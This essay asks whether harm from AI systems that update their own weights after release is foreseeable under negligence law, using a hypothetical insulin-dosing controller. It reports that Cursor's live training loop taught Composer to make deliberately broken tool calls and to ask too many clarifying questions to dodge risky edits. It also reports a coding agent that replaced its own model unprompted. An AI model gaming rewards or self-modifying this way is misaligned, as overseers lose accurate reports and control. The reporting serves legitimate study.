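# Can harms from AI systems that change their own weights stay foreseeable and insurable?

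## How a deployed AI system comes to change its own weights

Continual learning is the practice of changing an AI model after its release, based on what it encounters in use. Most AI products do not work this way. Their makers train, test and release a model, and its weights then stay the same. If a system that keeps learning injures someone, the version that did the harm may differ from every version its maker examined. A court then has to decide whether a reasonable maker would have anticipated the injury, and an insurer has to decide whether a risk that keeps changing can be priced. Much depends on what changes, how often, and how much say people still have in the changes.

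### Weights, and why most models keep them fixed

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what it does with an input. Modern AI models are neural networks, large webs of simple units, and every connection between two units has a weight that sets how strongly one affects the other. The weights start out random and training adjusts them, as Transformer's early-2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn* describes. A training program shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a small step that way. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, this way on an enormous body of text, then use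 human ratings in further rounds of training to push them towards acceptable behaviour.

After that, the weights normally stay the same. A model is called frozen if its weights do not change while people use it, so telling a frozen chatbot that it gave a good answer does not change its weights.

Chatbots with a memory also have frozen weights. When Claude brings up something a user mentioned last month, the software around the model has kept notes of the chat in a separate database and added them to the model's input. If the notes are deleted, nothing of the conversation remains. People in the industry often call this continual learning as well, which causes confusion. Arize's *What Is Continual Learning?*, a vendor's guide, distinguishes changing the weights from storing memories or rewriting instructions, which change only what the model receives. Only a change of weights counts as continual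 learning in the strict sense.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique, is a borderline case. It leaves the original weights unchanged but trains a small extra set, called an adapter, that works alongside them and changes the system's behaviour. For people affected by the system, a new adapter is a change of weights like any other.

Developers have good reasons to freeze a model's weights at release. A network's knowledge is spread across all its weights, so training it on something new tends to overwrite something old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw this in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and according to *Transformer* it also afflicts today's large models. If every user's feedback altered the model, a determined group could teach it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that learning after release might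 invalidate the safety tests done before it. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, from September 2026, adds that engineering teams have to deal with privacy, poisoning (someone deliberately feeding the system bad data), keeping an audit trail, and rolling back updates that go wrong.

### Four ways the weights can change

An update is a single change to a deployed system's weights, whoever or whatever triggers it. Updates can happen in several ways, and people decide less in each of the following than in the one before. Staff may retrain the model from time to time and release a new version. An automatic process may adjust the weights every few hours or days based on what users do. A model may write its own training material, which a fixed procedure then uses to train it. Or a model may write new values directly into its own weights.

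Periodic retraining by staff is by far the most familiar way to change a deployed system's weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, supplies a typical case. In May 2026 it released Composer 2.5, a coding model that staff had built from the same open-source starting point as Composer 2, with more training and harder practice tasks. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* notes that most language model providers release a new named model every few months, and explains why Cursor took a different approach with Tab.

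### Cursor's loop and the two faults it learned

Cursor's Tab feature guesses a programmer's next change and offers it as a suggestion. It handled over 400 million requests a day, and the engineers turned users' responses to its suggestions into a reward, a number that the training process tries to increase. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, showing it scores on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor released a new version to users every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

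In March 2026 Cursor described applying the same idea to Composer, which goes beyond completing lines to read files, run commands and edit whole programs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains the cycle of reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Software in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work, and data pipelines turn billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions into reward signals. The training system uses these rewards to calculate changes to all the model's weights, then updates them. Automatic tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, check the new version for any marked loss of ability. If the results are good, the new version goes live and the cycle begins again.

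Each training cycle takes about five hours, so several versions can ship in a day. The method relies on this speed because reward signals are most useful when they concern the version being trained. If releases were slow, the engineers would be correcting a model that users no longer had. A month of testing between updates would therefore make this kind of learning work less well.

The loop did what Cursor wanted. In live comparisons on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest for so much data, and Jackson and colleagues admit that the reward signal is noisy.

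The loop also taught the model two unwanted behaviours. The first was making deliberately broken tool calls. Composer has to call tools to do its work, such as a command that opens a file, and a call with a mistake in it fails. The training system originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so an invalid call could never receive a bad score. On a task where failure was likely, an honest attempt would on average receive a negative score, so training shifted the weights towards deliberately broken calls on hard tasks. The engineers had intended the similar incentive in Tab, where silence scores zero and beats a bad guess, but they created this one by accident. Staff removed it by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

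The other fault was harder to see. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Any single question might have looked appropriate, because Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if staff had not intervened. They noticed the problem by monitoring the share of responses that contained edits, and changed the reward function until the rate steadied.

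Jackson and colleagues concede that such reward hacking (raising the score without doing the job) is a bigger danger when a model learns from live use, because it can exploit every point where the system's parts connect. They also argue that cheating is harder to get away with there, because real users complain where a benchmark would record a higher score. That is fair for a code editor, where a programmer sees a bad edit and reacts within the hour, and the bug can usually be undone. The argument is much weaker where the person affected cannot see the error, or where the first sign of a problem is an injury. User complaints also did not prevent Cursor's broken tool calls, because those examples never reached the part of the system that could have penalized them.

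### A model that writes its own training data

In Cursor's loop, the raw material for training comes from users. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL in which the model writes its own. Given a passage of text, the model lists implications and restatements of it, much as a student rewrites lecture notes to remember them better. The researchers call this list a self-edit. A standard training step then adjusts the model's weights using the self-edit, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

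An outer loop around this one trains the model to write notes that change its weights more usefully. The model drafts several sets of notes, called self-edits, for each passage, and the system trains a separate copy of the model on each set. The system then trains the model to imitate the set that produced the copy with the best answers.

The test used SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, and a model of 7 billion weights. Without the passage in view, the unmodified model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training it on the raw passage raised this only to 33.5%. Training it on notes about the passage raised the score to 39.7% when the model wrote them without practice, 46.3% when GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, wrote them, and 47.0% when the model wrote them after practising with SEAL. When the researchers used 200 passages at once, SEAL still scored highest, at 43.8%.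 In a separate trial on visual puzzles, a smaller model that had practised choosing its own training settings solved 72.5%, against 20% without the practice. However, the researchers had picked a handful of puzzles that they knew the model could solve under the right settings.

SEAL is a laboratory system. When it learns passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones declines as edits accumulate, which is another case of catastrophic forgetting. Each trial of a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to train and test a whole model to score it, whereas most reward schemes need only a single quick pass through a model or a simple check of the answer. SEAL also needs ready-made questions with known answers, which are rarely available outside benchmarks. People still choose how the weights are updated and what counts as an improvement. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies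 for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but in SEAL and in that follow-up study it consists of training data and a few settings, which a fixed method applies.

### A model that edits its weights directly

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) removed that fixed method too. It gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and asked it to improve itself without any training. The session blocked the tools normally used to compute which way each weight should move. The model could run Python code to read and replace its weights, inspect the internal signals its layers produced, and run itself up to 20 times on practice mathematics problems. Before it began, it received a diagnosis of its own failures, the most common of which was reasoning until it hit the length limit without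 giving an answer.

The model's main tool was a paired test. The edited and unedited versions answered the same problems with the same random seeds, so that differences in score came from the edit rather than chance. In one session the model compared its internal signals on answers that finished with those on answers that did not, and tried weakening the difference in a late layer, but the test results were unfavourable. It then removed 5% of that signal in an early layer and kept the edit because the results were favourable in every test. That edit raised accuracy on fresh problems from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small gain for such an elaborate procedure.

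A revised procedure did better. The framework now checked each proposed edit once on reserved problems that the model could not otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. In the first eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, and another added 4.0 points. The larger gain came from slightly increasing a timing setting in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers reached the length limit before finishing. The improvement is real, but it came from finishing more answers in time rather than from learning new mathematics, so it was easier to achieve than the headline figure might suggest.

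In a more surprising result from the same paper, the researchers overwrote a small block of weights in a copy of the model with noise until the copy solved nothing, then told the model only that some values were corrupt. The model located the faulty part and capped the extreme values. The repaired copy scored 33.0% on problems where the intact model scored 58.5%.

Results depended heavily on model size. Smaller models from the same family got the same task and tools. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion model broke itself in every test and withdrew only at the end, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Each session of the 27-billion model started from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate. The 490 test problems also came from the same pool of mathematics problems as the practice set, and an edit that helps a model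 finish its calculations could still alter how it answers a medical question. Fan and colleagues want every self-made version to be evaluated for safety as well as task performance, and a person to confirm it before use.

All of this happened because researchers set it up. But in controlled experiments described in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, a coding agent replaced the model it ran on without being told to.

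### How common this is in late 2026

Language models that people talk to or build on rarely change their weights in use. According to Transformer's account of early 2026, frontier models were frozen once deployed. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners, found that 70% of teams running AI agents relied on prompting off-the-shelf models and did not tune weights. The remaining 30% is only a loose upper bound on the share of teams whose agents change weights in use, because a team can tune a model before launch and then run it frozen. By September 2026, Gradient Flow saw milder forms of self-modification arriving, in which systems keep memories and revise their own instructions while a person approves the changes. It judged routine weight updates a harder step that teams did not yet trust.

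Cursor is the best-documented exception, but the evidence for it dates from March. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported at the end of November that the product had become Grok Build and kept the software that runs its coding agent. Another exception may have been xAI's Grok 4.20, which AIgazine described in February 2026 as following a weekly cycle of deploying, collecting user feedback, learning and validating. The description gives few details, so it is unclear how much of the cycle was automated.

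Outside language models, by contrast, systems that predict which advertisement a person will click have long adjusted their weights as new examples arrive, because what people search for changes by the hour. Educative, a provider of programming courses, gives Google's ad ranking as its standard example of this practice. Social media feeds that adapt to each user are similar. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announced a continual-learning feature from MVTec, a maker of industrial image-recognition software, for production lines where conditions change.

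Deployed systems routinely change their weights where a mistake wastes an advertisement, but rarely where a mistake could do much more harm. Researchers are working to extend the practice. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core, and the module updates its own weights as it runs. Google's Nested Learning work gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. He also warned that when several learning systems run in parallel, it becomes hard to tell which one made a mistake. A court would face the same difficulty.

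### An invented case: the dosing controller

Suppose a company sells an insulin-dosing device to 10,000 people with diabetes. A sensor measures each patient's blood sugar, and a model on the device, the dosing controller, sets the dose. All 10,000 devices share one set of weights. The company tests the controller thoroughly in early January, and it performs well. Starting the following week, an automatic process collects the readings from every device, scores the doses and sends out new weights once a week. This is the same kind of loop that Cursor runs, but it is slower and updates a model that doses insulin instead of one that writes code.

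The reward is based on how close a patient's average glucose is to a target, since a high average over years damages eyes, kidneys and nerves. But this reward can score a dangerous day above a safe one. If the target is 120 milligrams per decilitre, a patient who stays at 130 all day misses it by 10. A patient who spends 22 hours at 130 and two hours at 45, low enough to cause confusion or a seizure, averages (22 × 130 + 2 × 45) / 24, or about 123, and misses it by only 3.

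For months this makes little difference, because the weekly changes are small and most patients have no such lows. But some patients exercise at night. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin for hours afterwards, so a dose that would be right on a quiet evening can be far too much. Many of these patients also eat after training and go to bed with raised glucose, and a larger bedtime dose lowers their daily average. Each update moves the weights a little further towards larger bedtime doses. Drift is the gap that develops between how a system behaved when tested and how it behaves now, and in this group of patients it has been growing since spring.

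Update 36 goes out in the second week of September and raises the bedtime dose for people who exercised that evening from generous to dangerous. One patient comes home from a late run, eats, and goes to sleep. Her glucose falls overnight, she has a seizure, and she survives with lasting brain damage. The version the company tested in January would have set a smaller dose from the same readings.

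## What negligence law requires a defendant to foresee

Suppose the patient with brain damage sues the company for negligence, the branch of civil law that makes people pay for harm caused by their carelessness. The company's lawyers will answer that nobody could have foreseen her injury, because no engineer chose the dose that caused it. The strength of that defense depends on how precisely the law requires a defendant to foresee harm. British and American judges worked out most of the rules in cases about fires, explosions and children at play, long before anyone sold software that learns.

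### What foreseeability means

Foreseeability is the legal test of whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. Courts judge this from what could have been anticipated at the time of the careless act and ignore what came to light later. Viscount Simonds wrote that "after the event even a fool is wise" in the Privy Council's decision in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), an Australian appeal known as *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*.

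The test does not require a defendant to predict the particular event. A builder who leaves a trench open beside a dark pavement cannot know who will fall in, or when, but is still liable. Likewise, the company did not need to know that this patient would have a seizure on this September night.

Foreseeability is also distinct from statistical probability. Suppose the controller has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a severe overnight low in any one patient on any one night. Few patients would worry about that risk. But across 10,000 patients, or 3.65 million patient-nights a year, the company should expect three or four such lows, with about a 97% chance of at least one. A court would not decide foreseeability by choosing one of these numbers. In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that foreseeability has no fixed point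 on the scale of probability. It found the defendant liable for an injury that was foreseeable but not particularly likely.

A defendant cannot escape liability by showing that it did not know of the danger. The American scholar Fowler Harper wrote in 1931, in a passage quoted in Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox*, that foresight draws on "general experience" and not on the experience of particular individuals. If the company's engineers had never heard that exercise makes insulin act more strongly, their ignorance would not excuse it, because any reasonable maker of insulin devices knows this. But any extra knowledge a defendant has can count against it. A maker that has received complaints about low blood sugar at night cannot plead that other makers would have suspected nothing. Rane argues that the creators of AI systems are the people who could foresee harmful behaviour, given time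 and resources, but that they currently have the least incentive to try. A test of actual knowledge would let them avoid liability by not investigating.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

A claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by taking less than reasonable care, and so caused her damage. Foreseeability can matter at several of these steps.

Duty concerns whether the defendant had to take care towards someone like the claimant. Under Lord Atkin's 1932 formula, which English judges still start from, people must avoid acts that they can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure their neighbour. A company that doses people with insulin plainly owes its patients this duty. To decide breach, the court weighs the foreseeable risk against the cost and trouble of reducing it, and asks whether a reasonable person would have taken the precaution that the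 defendant skipped.

The claimant must also prove that the breach made a difference, which does not depend on foreseeability. The January weights would have set a smaller dose, so she can show that the updates mattered. Liability is then limited by what Americans call proximate cause and English lawyers call remoteness. A defendant does not pay for a type of loss that was not reasonably foreseeable when the breach happened. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this test in *Armstead v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Company Ltd* (2024) and placed the burden on the defendant to prove that a loss is too remote.

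American states disagree about whether foreseeability belongs in the duty analysis. The disagreement matters because a judge decides duty as a question of law, as Smith (2023) explains in a study of Iowa. Where foreseeability counts toward duty, a judge who thinks no reasonable maker would have foreseen the injury can end the case before a jury hears about the weekly updates. Until 2009, Iowa's judges weighed foreseeability when deciding duty, along with the relationship between the parties and public policy.

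The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, wrote the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that binds a state only if the state's courts adopt it. As Steenson (2023) describes it, the Third Restatement removes foreseeability from the duty decision and makes it a factor in deciding breach. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). Wind had blown a trampoline from a yard onto a gravel road, where a motorist came upon it, lost control and crashed. The trial judge dismissed his claim, partly on the ground that the trampoline's owners owed him no duty. The Supreme Court revived the claim and told lower courts to stop considering foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists. *The Impact of Delegating Foreseeability Analysis to the Finder of Fact* (2015) examines this change.

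Other states still rely heavily on foreseeability at the duty stage. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) considers this the stage where people injured by autonomous AI agents face the worst obstacles. Abungu proposes that judges in those states accept that, in general, such agents may injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse, and leave the detailed facts to later stages.

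### Whose injury, and what kind of harm

The most famous American case on foreseeability in negligence is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). Two railway guards tried to help a man with a parcel who had jumped aboard a moving train, one pulling him and the other pushing, and the parcel fell. It contained fireworks, and the explosion knocked down some scales, which struck Helen Palsgraf as she waited on the platform. The New York Court of Appeals ruled for the railway. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that nothing about a parcel wrapped in newspaper would have warned even a very cautious person that it could cause wreckage throughout the station. The guards might have been careless with the man's parcel, but they had breached no duty to Palsgraf. The dissent argued that everyone owes a duty to the world at large, and the states are still divided along roughly these lines.

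Under *Palsgraf*, defendants owe no duty of care to people outside the range of foreseeable danger. That rule offers little protection to a company whose own customer is the victim. If the patient had passed out at the wheel and hit a cyclist, the company could at least have argued that the cyclist was outside that range.

In *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*, the Privy Council held that a careless defendant is liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". It rejected an English rule from 1921 that made careless defendants liable for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. A ship's crew had carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil into the water 600 feet from a wharf where welders were working. According to Open Casebook's *Wagon Mound No. 1*, molten metal from the welding ignited cotton waste floating on the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf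 and two ships. The trial judge had found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water, so the defendant was not liable for the fire. The oil had also foreseeably fouled the wharf's slipways, but liability for that damage did not extend to the fire.

Owners of the damaged ships also sued over the fire, and in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966), or *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, the outcome was the opposite. This time the evidence showed that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer ought to have known that the oil could ignite on water, if only in very exceptional circumstances. Lord Reid held that a reasonable person neglects a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. According to *The Wagon Mound No.2*, the harm here was unlikely but serious, and preventing it would have cost nothing.

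Judges held the same fire unforeseeable in 1961 and foreseeable in 1966 because they had different findings before them about what a ship's engineer should know. The outcome of a claim over an AI system whose weights change every week could easily depend in the same way on which experts testified about what engineers understood at the time.

### A lamp and a cauldron

The word "kind" is vague, and the outcome of a case can depend on how a court interprets it. In each of two cases from 1963, an explosion that nobody expected burned someone, but the courts reached different results.

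In the House of Lords case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended while they went for tea, with a tent over it and lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys aged eight and ten went in to explore. The younger knocked a lamp into the hole, paraffin escaped and vaporised, and the lamp's flame made the vapour explode. Flames shot up thirty feet, and the boy fell in and was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts dismissed the claim on that ground.

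The Lords allowed the boy's appeal. It was foreseeable that a boy playing with a paraffin lamp might burn himself, and this boy did. Lord Guest did not regard burning by liquid paraffin and burning by paraffin vapour as different types of accident. Lord Jenkins thought it would be wrong to compensate a boy who tipped the lamp over himself but not one whose lamp exploded in his face. Lord Reid described the lamp as "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably. The burns were worse than anyone would have expected, but this made no difference because a defendant is liable for the full extent of a foreseeable kind of injury.

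Nine months later, a factory worker relied on this reasoning in the Court of Appeal and lost. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), someone accidentally knocked a loose asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800°C. Nobody was worried, and two men went closer to see where the cover had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the bystanders, including Doughty. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over twenty years. Experiments after the accident showed that above 500°C the material gives off water, which turns to steam and throws the liquid out.

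Doughty's barrister argued that a falling cover might cause a splash, that everyone knew a splash would burn, and that the eruption was only a more dramatic splash. All three judges rejected this, including Lord Pearce, who as a judge in *Hughes* had called the explosion there "but a variant of the foreseeable". He found it "quite unrealistic" to call the eruption a variant of splashing.

Both decisions could have gone the other way if the judges had described the injuries differently. In the worker's case, "burns from hot liquid leaving the bath" were foreseeable, but "burns from a chemical eruption" were not. In the Edinburgh case, "burns from a paraffin lamp" were foreseeable, but "burns from a vapour explosion" were not. The judges used the broad description for the boy and the narrow one for the worker. They said this was because everyone knew a lamp could burn a child, whereas nobody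 had reason to fear the cover.

Lord Justice Diplock gave a better reason for rejecting the claim, which was that the company had not breached its duty. Given what anyone knew at the time, it could have put the cover into the bath on purpose without being careless. Knocking it in by accident was therefore not a breach either, since it splashed nobody. On this reading, *Doughty* is consistent with describing the harm broadly as burns, because the claim failed on breach before the court needed to classify the harm. But Lord Justice Harman said the damage was "of an entirely different kind" from a splash, and defendants can quote him. Doughty also lost even though one precaution, fastening the cover down, would have prevented both a splash and the eruption.

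### How broad is too broad?

In *Jolley*, the judges disagreed about how broadly to describe the danger that had to be foreseeable. A local council had left an abandoned boat to rot for more than two years on grass where children played, despite residents' complaints. A 14-year-old and his friend decided to repair it and jacked it up. The boat fell on the 14-year-old and left him paraplegic, as Litigation Letter's *Children's Mischief is Foreseeable* reported, and the trial judge awarded him £621,710. The Court of Appeal overturned the award. It accepted that small children might foreseeably fall through the rotten wood, but not that older boys would try to repair the boat. The House of Lords sided with the trial judge. According to *Jolley v Sutton*, its judges described the danger much more loosely, as children meddling with the boat and getting physically hurt in some way, which covers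 injuries from nearly anything a child could do with it.

Other courts have distinguished types of harm in odd ways. In *Remoteness in the Supreme Court*, a note on *Armstead*, Alexander Waghorn of the London School of Economics contrasts two decisions from the 1960s. One treated Weil's disease, a bacterial infection, as a different type of harm from food poisoning, while the other treated frostbite as the same type as a common cold. Waghorn thinks the case law is probably irreconcilable.

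Any loss can be accurately described in many ways. In *Armstead* a careless driver damaged a hired car, and the woman who had hired it owed the hire company £1,560 for the days it spent under repair. Her loss was a financial loss, a contractual liability, a liability to a hire company, and a liability to a hire company for lost use of a car, and it looks less foreseeable with each added detail. The Supreme Court let her recover the money but described her loss in two different ways in the same judgment. Waghorn blames the lack of a settled reason for having a remoteness rule, without which a judge has no principled way to choose a description. The justices said the rule spares defendants an excessive burden but did not explain when a burden becomes excessive.

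### The American scope-of-risk test

Section 29 of the Third Restatement makes the choice less arbitrary. It limits liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", meaning wrongful in civil law (quoted in Reynolds and Scales, 2010, *New Duty and Causation Analysis*). The court identifies what the defendant did carelessly, works out which dangers made it careless, and asks whether the injury came from one of those dangers. In a stock teaching example, an adult hands a loaded gun to a child, which is careless because the child may shoot someone. If the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, the adult is not liable for the toe, because the gun's weight did not make it careless to hand over.

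The reason for blaming the defendant therefore determines how the harm is described, which leaves the lawyers less room to choose their own description. Leaving lit lamps by an open tent was careless because a child might get burned, so the boy in Edinburgh would also win under section 29. Foreseeability is still part of the test. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Iowa Supreme Court Adopts "Risk Standard" For Determining Proximate Cause* points out that jurors have to consider the range of harms that the defendant's conduct risked, and a defence lawyer will try to keep that range narrow. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2022) openly treated whether the law should hold the defendant responsible as a question of policy.

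### Which description fits the seizure

The patient's injury can be described in increasing detail as bodily harm from a medical device, harm from too much insulin, or dangerously low blood sugar during the night after evening exercise. A fourth description adds the cause, which was a flaw in the reward that led 36 weekly updates to raise the bedtime doses of people who exercise late. The company should have foreseen the harm under the first three descriptions, because overdose is the obvious danger of any machine that gives insulin and doctors have long warned patients about exercise. But a court could well accept that no reasonable maker would have foreseen the whole chain of events in January. Abungu expects that claimants in AI cases will generally describe the risk in general terms, while defendants will point to the particular chain of events.

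A court would probably settle on "overdose" or something close to it. The facts are closer to the Edinburgh lamp case than to the factory cover case, because insulin is a known source of danger and the updates made it cause harm in an unexpected way. The company would reply that its reward function was like the asbestos cement, a familiar thing with a hidden property. But nobody in the factory had reason to think that a cover in the bath would explode, while every maker of an insulin device has reason to keep doses within safe limits, whatever might raise them. A hard cap on the bedtime dose protects a patient from a flawed reward, a software bug or a failing sensor, and engineers can build the cap without knowing which of these will occur.

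Section 29 gives the same answer more directly. Suppose the company was careless because it scored doses with no penalty for low blood sugar, or because it sent out new weights without checking them on people who exercise in the evening. Either would be careless because patients might get too much insulin, which is how this patient was harmed. Legal scholars who write about AI mostly favour describing the foreseeable harm this broadly. Abungu cites Maarten Herbosch, who thinks a foreseeable category of harm is enough, and Gabriel Weil, who would hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues think it is unclear how courts will decide what was unforeseeable in AI cases. In an English court, the company would also have the burden of proving that the injury was too remote.

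Even a broad description of the harm excludes some injuries. If an update had kept the device's radio running until the battery overheated and burned the patient's arm, "overdose" would not cover the injury. She would have to show that burns were a foreseeable danger of changing the weights, which would be much harder.

If the harm is described as an "overdose", the patient gets past remoteness, but she still has to prove breach. People who take insulin have lows even under the most careful treatment, so a low does not by itself prove carelessness. On the facts so far her case is strong, because a penalty for lows in the reward would have cost the company almost nothing, and under *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* a company has little excuse for ignoring a serious risk that it could reduce so cheaply. If the company had included the penalty, capped the dose and tested every update on evening exercisers,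 and the drift had still got through, a court could find the overdose entirely foreseeable and still hold that the company was not negligent.

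## Does learning after release make harm unforeseeable?

The case against the company has so far treated the dosing controller like any other dangerous device. Some lawyers and philosophers think this is a mistake, because a machine that keeps learning acts on experience its maker never saw. If they are right, the patient could prove that the updates caused her overdose and still be owed nothing.

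### The argument for a gap

The lawyer Curtis Karnow made a legal argument that learning can make harm unforeseeable in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). He imagined Alef, a system that directs air traffic over a whole region. Alef consists of many small programs, written by aircraft manufacturers, pilots, control-tower staff and sometimes Alef itself, and programs join and leave all the time. It handles new problems by comparing them with old ones. If collision warnings go off long before a collision is near, Alef may start to ignore them and send aircraft too close to obstacles, although nobody told it to. Karnow concluded that courts should treat such misjudgments as superseding causes, meaning later events so unexpected that they end a defendant's responsibility. He compared them to unexpected fog or storms.

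The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its usual name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argues that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control. The maker of a machine that learns while it operates cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so Matthias concludes that blaming the maker would be unjust. Since society will not give up such machines, he argues, it has to live with harms for which nobody is responsible.

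The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a learning system does depends partly on what it meets after release.
2. Nobody can trace a harmful decision back through that experience to something a particular person did.
3. People are liable only for harm they could have foreseen.
4. So some harms have no liable author.

American writers have since developed different parts of it. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, worried that courts might treat a system's experiences after release as a superseding cause, because even a careful designer cannot control them. Yavar Bathaee asked in 2018 how a "reasonable person" could foresee what the system's own builders could not. Huberman, a legal theorist, stressed that machine learning may produce harm that nobody can trace to a wrongful act by a designer, manufacturer or user. Karnow (2013) returned to the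 subject with robots in mind in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, and suggested that negligence and strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) would both probably fall short.

### The maker shapes what the system learns

The controller's weights in September depended on readings that the company could not have seen in January. But the company wrote the reward, which determined the direction in which those readings changed the weights. The reward was based on average glucose and did not count lows. An engineer who asked in January what weekly training would do to people who exercise, eat and go to bed with high glucose could have worked out that their doses would rise, though not how far or how fast. Cursor's two faults also came from gaps in the reward. Experience after release makes the details of the changes unpredictable, but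 the maker can often predict their direction.

Courts judge foresight at the time of the careless act, and a company that sends out new weights every week acts every week, not only at release as the argument assumes. By September, the company had 35 earlier updates to look back on and months of readings from 10,000 patients, so it could not defend an update that month by pointing out how little it knew at release.

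If the company replies that it checked each update and saw nothing wrong, the strength of that defense depends on how it checked. Suppose that 2% of patient-nights involve both evening exercise and high bedtime glucose. A random sample of 50 patient-nights would then have about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of including none of them. A sample that deliberately included them would have shown the dose rising. Because the reward had an obvious weak spot there, a careful maker would have tested those nights.

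The sceptics have a stronger case the less the maker does after release. If each device changed its own weights, like the self-editing model in Fan and colleagues' experiments, and reported nothing back, the company's only act would be the decision to sell it. That decision could still be careless, because it gave up the company's means of finding out what the device was doing. But the patient would have to argue that the product itself was a bad idea, instead of pointing to a bad update in September, and judges are more reluctant to condemn a whole product.

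### Tracing a dose to an update

Nobody could say how particular patients' readings changed particular weights, because millions of readings went in and all the weights changed together. The patient needs to show that the version on her device gave her more insulin than a careful company's version would have, and she can do that by comparing versions, without tracing individual weight changes.

If the company kept its old weights, an expert can feed the patient's readings from that night into any version and see what dose it would have set. If no update lowered the dose, six replays are enough to find which of the 36 updates took it past a safe limit, because each replay halves the number of candidates and 2^6 is 64.

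The method fails if the company deleted the old versions. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, regards accurate logs as part of careful development, especially for agents that keep learning after release. American courts can shift the burden of proof when evidence is missing. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Abungu cites, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and no witness could say how. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. By the same logic, a company that deleted its old weights would have to prove that its updates did not cause the overdose.

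Alef is a much harder case. Its parts come from many makers and change from moment to moment, so no single part lasts long enough to blame, and tracing could fail. The dosing controller comes from one company and changes once a week, but it would be more like Alef if it relied on a second company's model that changed without notice.

### How much the maker has to foresee

Karnow accepts that the foreseeability test concerns the type of harm, and he is right that a vague expectation that software sometimes fails does not meet it. But the harms in his own examples are of a foreseeable type. When Alef goes wrong, aircraft fly too close to obstacles or run out of fuel, and these are the dangers that air traffic control exists to prevent. Only the reasoning that led Alef there was unforeseen. Karnow infers from the unforeseeable misjudgment that nobody is liable, an inference that the House of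 Lords rejected in *Hughes*, where a paraffin lamp exploded.

Another of Karnow's examples is more persuasive. In 1995 a new IBM operating system exposed a flaw in a common disk controller, and the combination could destroy people's data. Karnow thinks neither manufacturer should be liable because no reasonable person would have predicted the cause. He may be right, but lost data is what one expects from a faulty disk controller. If the manufacturers are not liable, it is because they took reasonable care, and a court can reach that result without calling the harm unforeseeable.

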